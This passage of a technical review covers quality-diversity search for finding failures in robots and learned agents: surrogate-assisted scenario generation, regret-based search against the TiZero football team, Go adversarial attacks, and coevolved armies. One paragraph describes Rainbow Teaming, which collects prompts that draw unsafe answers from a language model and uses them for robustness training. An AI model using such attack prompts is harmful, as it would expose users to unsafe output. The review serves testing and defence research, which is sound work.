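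A more lifelike user would also be less predictable. The simulated user in the bottle experiment was deterministic, so the same scenario always gave the same result. If the user varied between attempts, a single unlucky run could put a mostly harmless scenario into a cell, and under the MAP-Elites rule it would stay there until another scenario scored higher. The usual remedy is to simulate each scenario several times and average both the fitness and the features. Fontaine and Nikolaidis also mention options that take less computation, such as adding repetitions only as the archive improves, or keeping a small group of scenarios in each cell instead of one.

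All of these need more simulation. One trial of 10,000 deterministic scenarios took about 20 minutes with 100 running in parallel, and repeating each scenario ten times would take more than three hours. He and colleagues have a similar problem because they train a new simulated person for every value of λ, and they name quality-diversity methods as one way to speed this up. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) reduced the simulation needed for the joystick task by replacing part of it with a learned predictor.

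## Predicting failures when simulation is slow: people and robots in one workspace

The joystick task in the earlier arm study lasted ten seconds at most, which made it practical to run 10,000 simulations per trial. Bhatt and colleagues then studied a person and a robot arm working side by side at a table, where each scenario took a couple of minutes to simulate. The simulator has to compute, moment by moment, where the person goes, what the robot infers from this and how the arm moves in response. Running 10,000 of these scenarios one after another would take about two weeks. Simulating physical contact takes even more compute. *GenPHRI* (2026), a system that builds simulated caregiving scenes, needed 254.4 GPU-hours to produce 50 of them, or about five GPU-hours each, counting failed attempts.

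### One table, three boxes

In the new task, the person sticks a label on each of three boxes and the robot stamps each one. They cannot work on the same box at once, and a run ends when both have finished or after 100 seconds. The table is L-shaped, with separate areas for the boxes. Each label fits only one box, so once the person picks up a label, they go to that box whatever the robot does. The robot can stamp the boxes in any order and is supposed to stay out of the person's way.

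The robot uses hindsight optimization, as in the joystick task, but now it infers the person's goal in order to avoid it. For each box g that the person may be heading for, the program finds F(g), the nearest box other than g that the robot has not yet stamped. It then gives each possible destination g′ the weight

w(g′) = Σ b(g), summed over all g for which F(g) = g′

where b(g) is the probability that the person is going to g. The arm moves along the weighted average of the straight lines to these destinations.

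The simulated person walks across a grid. Every step has a small cost, bumping into an obstacle has a large one, and arriving at the right box brings a reward. In the main experiments the person's behavior follows fixed rules, and the search varies only the positions of the boxes, which makes six numbers. Fitness is the completion time. Bhatt and colleagues built two archives:

- **Distance and wrong-goal probability:** the smallest distance between two boxes, in 27 intervals, and the highest probability that the robot gave to a wrong box at any moment, in 65 intervals.
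- **Path length and waiting:** how far the robot's hand traveled, in 20 intervals, and how long either partner waited for the other to leave a box, in 50 intervals.

The wrong-goal probability distinguishes delays that occur when the robot infers the wrong goal for the person from those that occur even when it infers the right one.

### Searching a prediction instead of a simulator

To save simulations, Bhatt and colleagues use a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts a scenario's outcome from its parameters. In an inner loop, a QD algorithm proposes box layouts and files them in a *surrogate archive* by the completion times and descriptors the network predicts, without running the simulator. An outer loop then runs some of these layouts in the full simulator and files them by their true results in a *ground-truth archive*, which is the final output. The program adds these results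 to the training data, retrains the network and starts again with an empty surrogate archive. Nikolaidis considers emptying the surrogate archive important because each retrained network tends to lead the search to different cells of the ground-truth archive.

Some proposed layouts put a box off the table or inside another box. The group's usual repair step corrects these before each simulation. The farther the repair has to move the boxes, the more the search subtracts from the layout's fitness, which discourages impossible layouts.

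From the box positions, the network first predicts two maps of the workspace, one showing where the person will spend time and the other where the robot will. It then uses the maps to predict fitness and descriptor. This design comes from *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022), which generated mazes and Super Mario levels to test game-playing programs. In the mazes, predicting a map first reduced the average error in the predicted length of the player's path from 152 steps to 97. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts the whole run step by step, including the tested controller's own actions. On three tasks (parking, driving and keeping a humanoid robot upright), its best searches found 22% to 79% more new failures than the best searches with earlier surrogates, using the same number of simulator runs.

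### What the gradients add

A simulator returns a completion time but gives no hint about which way to move the boxes to make it longer. A neural network does, because the calculation used to train it can also compute a gradient, which lists how much the prediction would change if each input changed slightly. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Differentiable Quality Diversity*, showed how to use gradients in a QD search. From a scenario θ, their algorithm makes a new candidate

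θ′ = θ + c₀∇f(θ) + c₁∇m₁(θ) + … + cₖ∇mₖ(θ)

where ∇f is the gradient of the fitness, ∇m₁ to ∇mₖ are the gradients of the k features in the descriptor, and the c's are randomly drawn coefficients. Suppose m₁ is the distance between the boxes. A positive c₀ with a negative c₁ then gives a layout that should take longer and have its boxes closer together. CMA-ES learns which coefficients bring the largest gains to the archive. With two features it has only three coefficients to adjust, even if the scenario itself has a thousand parameters.

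The benefit can be large. On a test function with 1,000 variables, MAP-Elites and CMA-ME each covered about 1% of the archive, while the gradient method covered all of it. A version of MAP-Elites that used only the fitness gradient covered less than 2%, so the gain came from the gradients of the features. The method is less dependable on other problems. In a test with generated images, its basic version covered 9% of the archive, while CMA-ME covered 26%. The gradient method reached 31% only after Fontaine and Nikolaidis changed the rule for its step size.

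Those tests used exact gradients, but on the shared table the gradients are computed from the network's predictions, so they are only as accurate as the network. Bhatt and colleagues therefore tested two versions of their method. SAS (surrogate assisted scenario generation) uses CMA-MAE in the inner loop and ignores the gradients. DSAS, the differentiable version, uses CMA-MAEGA. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2022) created CMA-MAEGA in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* by adding the cell thresholds of CMA-MAE to the gradient method.

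### Results after 10,000 simulations

Bhatt and colleagues compared both versions with CMA-MAE, MAP-Elites and random sampling, none of which used a surrogate. They also repeated the two-bottle joystick task, with bottle distance and user variation as features. Each method was allowed 10,000 full simulations per trial. SAS and DSAS ran for five trials and the other methods for ten. The table gives the average QD-scores.

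| Method | Joystick task | Shared table: distance and wrong-goal probability | Shared table: path length and waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSAS | 21,400 | 106,875 | 19,262 |
| SAS | 21,043 | 112,962 | 18,734 |
| CMA-MAE | 17,972 | 87,400 | 15,612 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 18,435 |
| Random sampling | 9,647 | 62,377 | 13,856 |

The paper doesn't report coverage, but its QD-scores imply a minimum, because no cell can score more than the time limit. The joystick archive has 2,500 cells and a 10-second limit, so its maximum QD-score is 25,000. From its score, DSAS must have filled at least 86% of the cells. By the same reasoning, SAS filled at least 64% of the 1,755 cells for distance and wrong-goal probability. For path length and waiting, the minimum for DSAS is only 19% of 1,000 cells.

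In that last archive, neither surrogate method was significantly better than MAP-Elites. Bhatt and colleagues explain that small random shifts of the boxes can produce many different path lengths, so MAP-Elites fills those cells easily. The gradients had mixed effects. DSAS did better than SAS on the joystick task but worse on distance and wrong-goal probability, and the difference on path length and waiting was not significant. Bhatt and colleagues suspect that gradients help more when a scenario has more parameters, since the joystick task has nine, compared with six for the others.

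Bhatt and colleagues report the savings in simulations only as curves, which show SAS and DSAS reaching high scores early, but exact counts exist for the earlier game experiments. In the maze experiments, the surrogate method needed about 34,000 simulations to reach the score that MAP-Elites had after 100,000. For the Mario levels, it needed about 2,500 simulations to reach a score that CMA-ME reached after 5,800.

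Surrogate methods run fewer simulations but can still take longer overall, because they also have to train and query the network. On the joystick task, where a simulation lasts seconds, they took longer than the other methods to reach the same score. They were faster on the shared-table task, and Bhatt and colleagues recommend them only where simulation is slow.

The advantage also shrank in an extra experiment where the search could vary the person's walking speed and how rationally they chose their steps, as well as the boxes. CMA-MAE without a surrogate then scored 120,687, about the same as SAS (120,790) and well above DSAS (106,573). Small changes in the person's behavior alter the whole run, which makes the outcome harder to predict. This is a serious limitation for adversary testing, where testers usually want to vary the opponent's behavior most.

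### Whether the search exploits the network's mistakes

A search for the highest predicted completion time tends to pick layouts whose times the network overestimates. If 1,000 layouts all take 50 seconds and the predictions scatter around that value, the highest prediction is for the layout whose time the network overestimates most.

When Bhatt and colleagues removed the penalty for repairs, no SAS or DSAS run could finish. The network makes predictions even for boxes far off the table, where it has no training data, and the search followed its errors to positions so extreme that the calculation broke down. Even with the penalty, only 2% to 4% of the predictions gave the correct cell, and the average miss was 6 to 11 cells. On the shared table, predicted completion times were off by a little over 3 seconds on average.

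Every result in the final archive comes from the full simulator, so a wrong prediction can waste a simulation but cannot put a false failure in the archive. The wasted run also becomes training data in a region where the network was wrong. In the game experiments, Bhatt and colleagues tested how much this correction matters. Simulating the whole surrogate archive each time used up the maze budget in six or seven rounds, whereas simulating a small, evenly spread selection allowed about 220. The second approach did much better, mostly because the network's errors could be corrected more often. Without such refinements, using a surrogate can be worse than using none. On the Mario levels, a basic version that simulated the whole surrogate archive and predicted no maps needed 10,000 simulations to reach the score that CMA-ME reached in 5,800 without a surrogate.

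Simulating the selected layouts exposes false alarms, but it can miss failures that the network wrongly predicts to be harmless, because the search may never select those layouts. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this from automated driving. It compared a search that used only a detailed simulator with one that skipped the simulator whenever a surrogate was confident of the result. Both had the same time budget, and the researchers confirmed all failures in the detailed simulator. To count kinds of failure, they grouped the failures from all their methods by how the vehicles moved.

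| Driving task | Failures: simulator only | Failures: with surrogate | Kinds found: simulator only | Kinds found: with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian | 76 | 164 | 60% | 11% |
| Another car cutting in | 129 | 88 | 83% | 17% |
| Highway lane change | 16 | 37 | 77% | 55% |

The surrogate found more failures in two of the three tasks but fewer kinds of failure in all three, which makes it a poor choice for a tester who wants variety. This result does not carry over directly to SAS and DSAS, because the surrogate guided an ordinary optimizer and was trained on data collected before the search. A QD search also selects layouts from regions where the predicted times are short, which can reveal that a prediction was too low. But nobody has measured how many failures SAS and DSAS miss. Sorokin and colleagues did check for missed failures with a different shortcut, a simplified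 simulator. They took a sample of the tests that the system had passed in that simulator and reran them in a detailed one, where the system failed 20% of the braking tests and 16% of the highway tests.

Drone tests show a similar mix of benefit and error. In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) trained a network to predict how close a drone would come to two obstacles, and counted any distance under 1.5 meters as critical. In the simulator, 42% of the tests chosen with the network's help were critical, compared with about 10% of randomly generated ones. But the typical prediction error rose from 0.5 meters on validation data to between 0.7 and 1.5 meters on the chosen tests. Shrinah and colleagues attribute the increase to flight routes that differ from the one in the training data. Choosing tests for their low predicted distances would also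 raise the error, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

Their tests had the most varied obstacle layouts in a comparison with competition entries, but the resulting flight paths were among the least varied. This is a reason to define the descriptor by what happens in the simulation, as Bhatt and colleagues do with path length and waiting. Varying the inputs can still help. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) made variety of test settings a second goal of a surrogate-guided search, and found up to 83% more distinct failures in a self-driving car and up to 40% more in a parking program.

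A surrogate also becomes outdated when the system under test changes. Xu and colleagues took 4,547 parking scenarios recorded while a controller was still learning and reran them with the finished controller. The failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%, with 71 failures becoming successes and 20 successes becoming failures. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) describes trust in a surrogate as a "measured, perishable relationship" that ends when someone retrains the model or the conditions drift. The robot's program stayed the same in the shared-table experiments, but if engineers fix a failure, they have to check the network again before using it to search for the next one.

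### A robot that heads for the person's box

In one scenario from a DSAS archive, the person has just labeled box 1 and the robot has stamped box 3. The robot still has to stamp boxes 1 and 2, and box 2 is closer. The person sets off for box 2.

The robot's best choice is box 2 if the person is going to box 1 or box 3, and box 1 if the person is going to box 2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot gives box 2 a probability of 0.4, box 3 0.35 and box 1 0.25. Box 2 is the person's most likely destination, but the weights for the robot's own movement are 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.6 for box 2 and 0.4 for box 1, so the arm also moves toward box 2. The 0.6 includes the 0.25 for box 1, although the person has already labeled that box. By the time the probability of box 2 is high enough to reverse the decision, the arm has to travel all the way back to box 1.

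Another scenario, from a SAS archive, caused a long delay although the robot never gave a wrong box a probability above 0.3. The boxes stood in different parts of the table, and the straight line between them took the arm close to its joint limits or to a collision with itself. The program then had to stop and replan, which in the simulation means first returning the arm to its starting position. A tester looking only for inference errors would have missed this failure.

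Wrong inferences are sometimes harmless. Bhatt and colleagues reversed the fitness score to look for fast runs and found a layout in which the pair finished in 31 seconds even though the robot at one point gave a wrong box a probability of 0.8. The boxes were so close together that the robot could switch from one to another almost at once.

### Four scenarios on a real arm

Bhatt and colleagues recreated both failures and two other scenarios with a real arm and one user, who copied the simulated person's movements while a depth camera tracked the user's hand. In one of the added scenarios, the person and the robot worked smoothly until both needed the same last box. In the other, the robot gave a wrong box a probability of 0.9, but this hardly affected the total time.

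As with the bottles, this shows that the failures can happen on a real arm, but not how often. Bhatt and colleagues did not run a study with freely acting users because they expected the failures to be so rare that the study would need very many participants, and because the arm's unexpected movements would raise safety concerns.

Tests on hardware also catch errors in the full simulator itself. During development, SAS and DSAS found "failures" that came from bugs in the simulation. For instance, the simulated arm could not reach some places that the real arm could, because of small errors in its geometry file. The search had exploited the simulator's errors, as it can also exploit the network's.

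### The general framework and its weakest part

In his 2024 overview, Nikolaidis treats the shared table as one case of a general procedure that repeats four steps: choose the scenario parameters, generate the scenario, evaluate it and update the archive. A tester can change the method for one step without redesigning the others. The surrogate speeds up evaluation, and the gradients help choose the parameters.

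The group generates more complicated scenes with a model trained on scenes that people have designed. The model turns a short list of numbers into a complete new scene in a similar style. The QD search varies only those numbers, and a repair program corrects scenes that break the rules. The group used this method to design kitchens for *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook together. In one kitchen, everything the players needed was beside one of them in a narrow corridor, so that player blocked the other's way.

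Bhatt and colleagues outline how testers could apply the procedure to other robots. For a robot that feeds people, fitness could be the number of failed bites, and the features could include how far the person can lean forward and how long they take to accept a bite. They did not run this experiment.

Realistic human behavior remains the hardest part. The simulated worker at the shared table never steps aside for the robot or changes plans because of it. Nikolaidis suggests learning a compact description of human strategies from data and using the QD search to vary it. *HRIBench* (2026), a set of tests for robots that work with people, already has richer simulated people. Each task has more than 50 variants, which differ in the person's timing and movements and in where the objects are. A search over such people would produce more believable failures, but the experiment with walking speed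 and rationality suggests that the surrogate would then save fewer simulations.

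## Finding the situations in which a trained football team plays badly

The robot experiments measured failure by the time taken, and the experimenters excluded impossible tasks by limiting or repairing the layouts. Impossible tasks are harder to exclude in a contest between two sides, because a legal position can be lost whatever one side does. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) dealt with this problem in simulated football. Its method, MADRID, uses a quality-diversity search to find starting positions from which a strong team of learned players does worse than another team would.

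The system under test was TiZero (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which was trained to play 11-a-side matches in a simulator called Google Research Football. TiZero controls the ten outfield players, and simple built-in rules control the goalkeeper. Training took 45 days on 800 CPUs and two GPUs. It began with weak opponents and the ball close to their goal, became harder in ten stages, and then continued against a growing pool of TiZero's own earlier versions. TiZero won 85% of its matches against other strong programs and lost 6.5%, and it won 95.8% of its matches on a public leaderboard. But these are averages over whole matches, so they can be high even if TiZero makes a mistake every time a certain rare position comes up.

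### Positions that nobody could save

If the fitness score only counted how often TiZero concedes a goal, the search would soon put an opposing striker in front of the goal with the ball and every defender at the other end of the field. Any team would concede in that situation, so TiZero's developers would learn nothing from it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening in a simpler setting, where a simulated mouse learns to find cheese in a maze. A second program chose the training mazes and favored those in which the mouse scored lowest. In most versions of the experiment, about 80% of the mazes it collected were unsolvable because walls cut off the cheese. At most about 18% of randomly generated mazes were unsolvable.

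The remedy is to score a scenario by *regret*, which is how much better the best possible policy would have done than the system under test. (A policy is whatever chooses the actions, here a neural network or a set of rules.) In a maze with no route to the cheese, regret is zero because even the best policy gets nothing. Regret is also zero where the mouse already plays perfectly. It is high only where the system under test does badly and another policy would have done well.

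### Estimating regret with imperfect teams

For football, Samvelyan and colleagues define the regret of TiZero, the target, in a given starting position as

regret = V(best, target) − V(target, target)

where V(A, B) is the average result for team A when it plays team B from that position. The result is 1 if A scores, −1 if B scores and 0 if nobody does. TiZero is team B in both terms. In the second term it also plays as team A, so the difference shows what team A loses by having TiZero make its decisions.

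Nobody has the best possible policy for 11-a-side football, so MADRID puts an existing one in its place, called a reference policy:

estimated regret = V(reference, target) − V(target, target)

The best policy does at least as well as any reference policy from the same position, so the first term is never too high and the estimate is a lower bound on the true regret. If TiZero and every reference policy miss the same easy chance, the estimate is zero and does not reveal the weakness.

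Other ways of estimating regret have similar weaknesses. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) trains a second agent alongside the first and estimates regret as the difference between their scores. As *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) points out, if the second agent is not optimal, the first only has to learn to match it. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) gives a score of zero to any scenario that no attempt has ever solved, because working out whether a solution exists is often impractical in complex settings. This removes impossible scenarios, but also solvable ones that have been too hard for every attempt so far.

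Computing a new best response for every scenario would give a tighter estimate, but *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) warns that the computation becomes heavy as the number of scenarios grows. MADRID avoids this by using many existing policies, ideally each good at something different.

### One cell by hand

This example uses invented numbers for one reference policy and the cell for positions with the ball on the left, just outside the penalty area. The search tries four positions in this order, running each four times with the reference policy as team A and four times with TiZero as team A. The "plain failure" column shows what the fitness would be if it measured only how badly TiZero did, which is −V(target, target).

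| Position | Reference policy as team A | TiZero as team A | Plain failure | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | scores 4 times: 1.00 | scores 4 times: 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | scores 3 times, no goal once: 0.75 | scores once, concedes once, no goal twice: 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | scores twice, no goal twice: 0.50 | concedes twice, no goal twice: −0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | concedes 4 times: −1.00 | concedes 4 times: −1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

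Position 1 fills the empty cell, position 2 replaces position 1, and position 3 replaces position 2. Position 4 does not replace position 3, because the reference policy also fails from position 4. A search that looked only for failure would have kept position 4.

Estimated regret can range from −2 to 2, and is negative wherever TiZero does better than the reference policy. Samvelyan and colleagues add 2 to each value when they compute the QD-score, so that none is negative.

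### Unavoidable crashes in driving tests

Tests of self-driving cars have the same difficulty, because a search for crashes also finds crashes that no driver could have prevented. In *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) write that existing studies have no principled way to tell avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones.

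In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues take an approach similar to regret. They look for crashes that the same driving system would have avoided with different settings, which take the place of the reference policy. They first tried searching for a crash and then for settings that prevent it. This sometimes found no avoidable crashes, because the first search had found crashes too severe for any settings to prevent. Searching for both at once worked better.

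*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) instead uses a geometric rule. A crash counts as avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 meters of free space to one side or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance. At v meters per second, the paper sets that distance at v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 meters, which is about 32 meters at 20 meters per second. By this rule, about 60% of the crashes its search found were avoidable, the highest share among the three methods compared. The share varied greatly with the tested car's speed policy, from 40% under one policy to 80% under the other.

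The rule takes little computation and needs no second driver. But Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves, and they call the result weak evidence that a weakness is correctable, since free road does not prove that a real controller could have used it. A reference policy that repeatedly scores from a position where TiZero fails is better evidence that TiZero's weakness there is correctable.

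### What the search could vary

A scenario in MADRID consists of 42 numbers, the starting x and y coordinates of the 20 outfield players and the ball. The archive divides the field into 160 regions for the ball's position and has one cell for each pairing of a region with one of 51 reference policies, or 8,160 cells in total. The reference policies are 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and the simulator's easy, medium and hard bots.

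Each run ends when a team scores or after 128 steps, which is about 13 seconds of a five-minute, 3,000-step match. The simulator is partly random, so the same shot may go in once and miss the next time. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore average each regret estimate over four repetitions. New positions come from CMA-ME, the version of MAP-Elites that learns which changes improve the archive. The search ran for 5,000 iterations, which took about 8.5 days on one GPU and ten CPUs, with three random seeds for each reference policy. If each combination of seed and reference policy needed a separate search, the total was about 1,300 GPU-days.

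The position of the ball is known before the simulation starts, unlike the features in the robot experiments that depended on what happened during the run. Anyone can fill a cell by putting the ball there, so coverage is not very informative here. The search is needed to find positions for the 20 players that make TiZero play badly.

### Evolved positions against random ones

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler methods. The "random baseline" places the players and the ball at random each time and keeps no archive. The "targeted baseline" uses the same archive as MADRID but fills it with random positions and never varies stored ones.

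The random baseline's average regret was slightly below zero, which means that TiZero did better than the reference policies on randomly chosen positions, as its match results would suggest. The targeted baseline kept up with MADRID in the early iterations and then fell behind. Both methods keep the best position found for each cell, so the later difference shows the value of using stored positions as starting points for new ones.

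In around 90% of the positions that MADRID collected, a nominally weaker reference policy outperformed TiZero. Reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the other runs ended without a goal. Later, stronger versions of TiZero produced the highest regret as reference policies, and the built-in bots were about as useful as versions from the middle of training. For the last of the 48 versions, one position in the archive has a regret of 1.75, or a total of 7 out of a possible 8 over four repetitions. Either the older version scored all four times and TiZero, playing the same side, conceded three times, or the older version scored three times and TiZero conceded all four.

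With only four repetitions, however, estimates that are high by chance can still get into the archive. Suppose that from some position TiZero and a reference policy each score half the time, and otherwise there is no goal. The true regret is zero, but four runs of each have a 9/256 chance, or about 3.5%, of giving an estimate of 0.75 or more. If the search tries 50 such positions in one cell, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them gets an estimate that high. The lower bound holds for true averages, so a noisy estimate that the archive kept because it was high can exceed the true regret.

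This has happened in at least one other quality-diversity experiment. *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that simulated walking robots from a MAP-Elites archive scored lower on replay than in the single run used to record each score. Luck of this kind probably explains some of MADRID's lead over the random baseline, which does not select for high scores. Its lead over the targeted baseline is more trustworthy because both methods select in the same way. Rerunning the finished archive many more times would show how much of the regret is real.

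### Eleven kinds of mistakes

The archive sorts positions by where the ball is, not by the kind of mistake. To find out what went wrong, Samvelyan and colleagues watched the positions with the highest regret and described 11 weaknesses.

Several weaknesses concern finishing near the opponent's goal. TiZero's players shoot from narrow angles, where the goalkeeper blocks the ball, while reference policies first move toward the middle. TiZero's players also miss easy chances because they shoot while sprinting. They hesitate before shooting, which was the most common weakness in comparisons with the built-in bots. Sometimes they do not go for a ball they could reach before the goalkeeper.

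The offside mistakes are more surprising. TiZero often passes to a teammate who is clearly offside, which gives the other team a free kick, whereas the reference policy keeps the ball, runs at the goal and scores. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that TiZero lacks a deep understanding of the rule. TiZero had the relevant information, since Lin and colleagues had added markers for potentially offside teammates to each player's observations.

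In other positions, TiZero's players shoot into their own goal, though the reference policies counterattack from the same positions and often score. One player sprints back and forth with the ball for no purpose. In another case, the whole team runs back to defend while the ball is near the opponent's goal, leaving a single attacker without support.

TiZero also defends badly against slow opponents. Its players always sprint, and its defenders mostly try to block an attacker's path instead of going for the ball. In one example, an attacker controlled by a reference policy moves slowly past three defenders and scores.

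Average regret was highest when the ball was near the goal that team A was attacking. This may partly reflect the 13-second limit, since a team that starts deep in its own half has little time to score. The limit also hides any weakness that takes minutes to show, such as poor use of the players' energy.

### How a weaker team can do better

These results are consistent with TiZero's match record. A team can be better on average than all 51 reference policies and still be worse than each of them in some situations, and the search looks for those situations. The search can also choose any of the 51 policies for comparison, so a policy that plays badly almost everywhere can still be used in the few cells where it plays well.

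TiZero's passing statistics suggest good teamwork, but MADRID found positions where that teamwork fails. In the matches reported by Lin and colleagues, TiZero averaged 19.2 passes and the hard built-in bot averaged 11.5. In some of MADRID's positions, however, TiZero's attacker runs on and shoots into the goalkeeper, while the built-in bots pass to a better-placed teammate.

Samvelyan and colleagues attribute such weaknesses to TiZero overfitting to both the situations and the opponents it met in training. Later in training, TiZero played only against earlier versions of itself. If these also sprinted all the time, its defenders had little practice against an attacker who walks. An earlier version may also have handled some positions well before further training changed how it played, and a bot with a fixed rule for when to shoot will apply that rule even in an unfamiliar position. Samvelyan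 and colleagues did not test these explanations separately, for instance by retraining TiZero against slower opponents and checking whether that weakness disappeared.

### What a map of positions leaves out

MADRID varied the starting positions and the policy used for comparison, but not the opponent's strategy, since team B was always the same finished version of TiZero. The slow attacker can also be seen as an opponent that TiZero fails to stop. Even then, the 51 opponents TiZero faced were ready-made and had not learned from playing against it, so this differs from a search that also evolves the opponents.

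An opponent can exploit a position in which the team plays badly only if it can bring that position about. MADRID scatters the players at random and then shifts them, without requiring that the result could arise in a match, so some of the weaknesses it finds may almost never matter. Others, such as the trouble with slow attackers, depend on what the opponent does, so an opponent could exploit them from many positions. The regret estimate does not distinguish between these cases. To find out which weaknesses matter, a tester could count how often positions like those in the archive occur in full matches, or train an opponent to steer the game toward them.

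The archive could also serve as training material. Samvelyan and colleagues leave this for future work, but a later method for language models provides some evidence that it could help. Rainbow Teaming, described in Samvelyan's thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), fills an archive with varied prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. Further training on those prompts made the model more resistant to new attacks, including those from another round of the same search. The thesis covers only one cycle of attack and retraining.

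Results from the board game Go are less encouraging. The program KataGo plays far better than any human, but an attacking program could trick it into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. To fix this, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the original attacker then never won. But after they trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, it won 92% of games with a slight variant of the old trick. The further training took only 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defense.

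Tseng and colleagues then tried nine rounds of alternating attack and defense. The final defender beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but a newly trained one won 81% of games against it, using less than 5% of the defender's compute. So even if TiZero learned to play every position in MADRID's archive well, an opponent that keeps learning might still beat it from nearby positions. The comparison is inexact because KataGo's extra positions came mostly from one type of attack, and a more varied collection might have protected it better. Tseng and colleagues name diversity in training as one of the two main gaps in current defenses.

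## Two armies evolved against each other in a battle game

MADRID compared TiZero with ready-made policies, whereas the attackers that beat KataGo kept learning after each repair. Coevolution brings this adaptation into the search by evolving both sides of a contest. In *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025) built GAME, a quality-diversity algorithm that does this, and used it to evolve varied armies for both sides of a simulated battle. They work at the IT University of Copenhagen and at the research arm of armasuisse, the Swiss defense procurement office, which funded the project. GAME evolves one side's armies while keeping the other's fixed, then switches, so each side takes a turn as the system under test.

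### Why contests break ordinary quality-diversity search

MAP-Elites assumes that each candidate has a fitness and a behavior of its own. This works as long as every candidate meets the same system under test. When both sides vary, the same army can score well against one opponent and badly against another. Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, therefore define both quantities for a pair of opponents:

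F(red, blue) = (f_red, f_blue), where f_red + f_blue = 1

B(red, blue) = b

Here f_red and f_blue are the two sides' scores, each between 0 and 1, and b is the behavior descriptor. (In the battle game the scores need not add up to 1, because both armies can suffer heavy losses, but they still depend on both armies.)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fitness is the share of the enemy's health that an army destroys:

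| | Against a blue army that stands still | Against a skilled blue army |
|---|---|---|
| Red army 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Red army 2 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Red army 2 is better against both opponents. But if the search tests red army 1 against the motionless opponent and red army 2 against the skilled one, it compares 0.90 with 0.55 and keeps the worse army. This would happen often, because poor opponents are much easier to generate at random than good ones.

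The behavior descriptor has a similar problem. A defensive army may react only when enemies come close. Against an opponent that never approaches, it behaves exactly like an army that does nothing, so the search puts both in the same cell.

Most earlier work avoids these problems by fixing one side, as MADRID did with TiZero. On a web page with the same title as the GAME paper, Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2026) object that the evolved side overfits to the fixed opponents, that the experimenter has to know good opponents beforehand, and that the two sides cannot respond to each other's progress. The first two objections matter little to someone testing a finished system, since the aim is to find what beats that system. They matter more if engineers will keep changing the system, or if no strong opponent exists yet.

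### How GAME takes turns

GAME calls the fixed opponents *tasks*. With the settings for the battle game, it works as follows.

1. Generate 100 random blue armies and fix them as the tasks.
2. Give each task its own archive, with room for 25 red armies.
3. Run 100,000 battles. For each one, make a new red army by varying elites from any of the archives, and let it fight a randomly chosen task. Add the red army to that task's archive if its behavior is new enough, or if it beats the fitness of the elite in its cell.
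4. Pool the elites from all the archives, up to 2,500 of them. Sort them into 100 clusters by behavior, and keep the fittest army in each cluster.
5. Fix these 100 red armies as the new tasks, and create an empty archive of blue armies for each.
6. Let the 100 old blue armies fight the 100 new red ones, and enter the results in the new archives, so that the blue search does not have to start from nothing.
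7. Evolve blue armies as in step 3, and continue to switch sides.

Each round of 100,000 battles is a generation. A run has 20 generations, ten for each side, which makes 2 million battles, not counting the small tournaments in step 6.

The separate archives solve the problem in the table above, because a red army now competes only with red armies that fought the same opponent. A new candidate can still descend from elites in any archive, so a tactic that works against one blue army is soon tried against others.

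Anne and Mouret (2023) had developed this inner search in *Multi-Task Multi-Behavior MAP-Elites* to find ways for a simulated humanoid robot with a damaged leg to stop itself from falling by putting one or both hands on a nearby wall. Each of the 200 tasks specified a posture, a kind of damage, a wall position and whether to use one hand or two. With a total of 25,000 simulations, the shared search solved 68% of the tasks and found about ten different solutions for each task it solved. Separate MAP-Elites searches with the same total budget solved 47% and found about five. Anne and Mouret think that 125 simulations per task were too few for a separate search to get far beyond its random start. In the battle game, each task gets about 1,000 battles per generation, so sharing probably helps there too.

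Step 4 partly undoes the benefit of the separate archives. It compares fitness scores earned against different opponents, so an army can score highest in its cluster because its opponent was easy. Anne and colleagues later found that, in three simpler games, choosing tasks this way was no better than choosing them at random.

### An archive that grows without a grid

GAME's behavior descriptor is a list of 2,560 numbers. A grid with only two intervals per number would have about 10^770 cells. Vassiliades and colleagues instead use a fixed set of cells that covers the whole space, but nobody knows beforehand which part of the space the battles will occupy. If most of the cells lie outside that part, all the behaviors fall into the few cells that remain.

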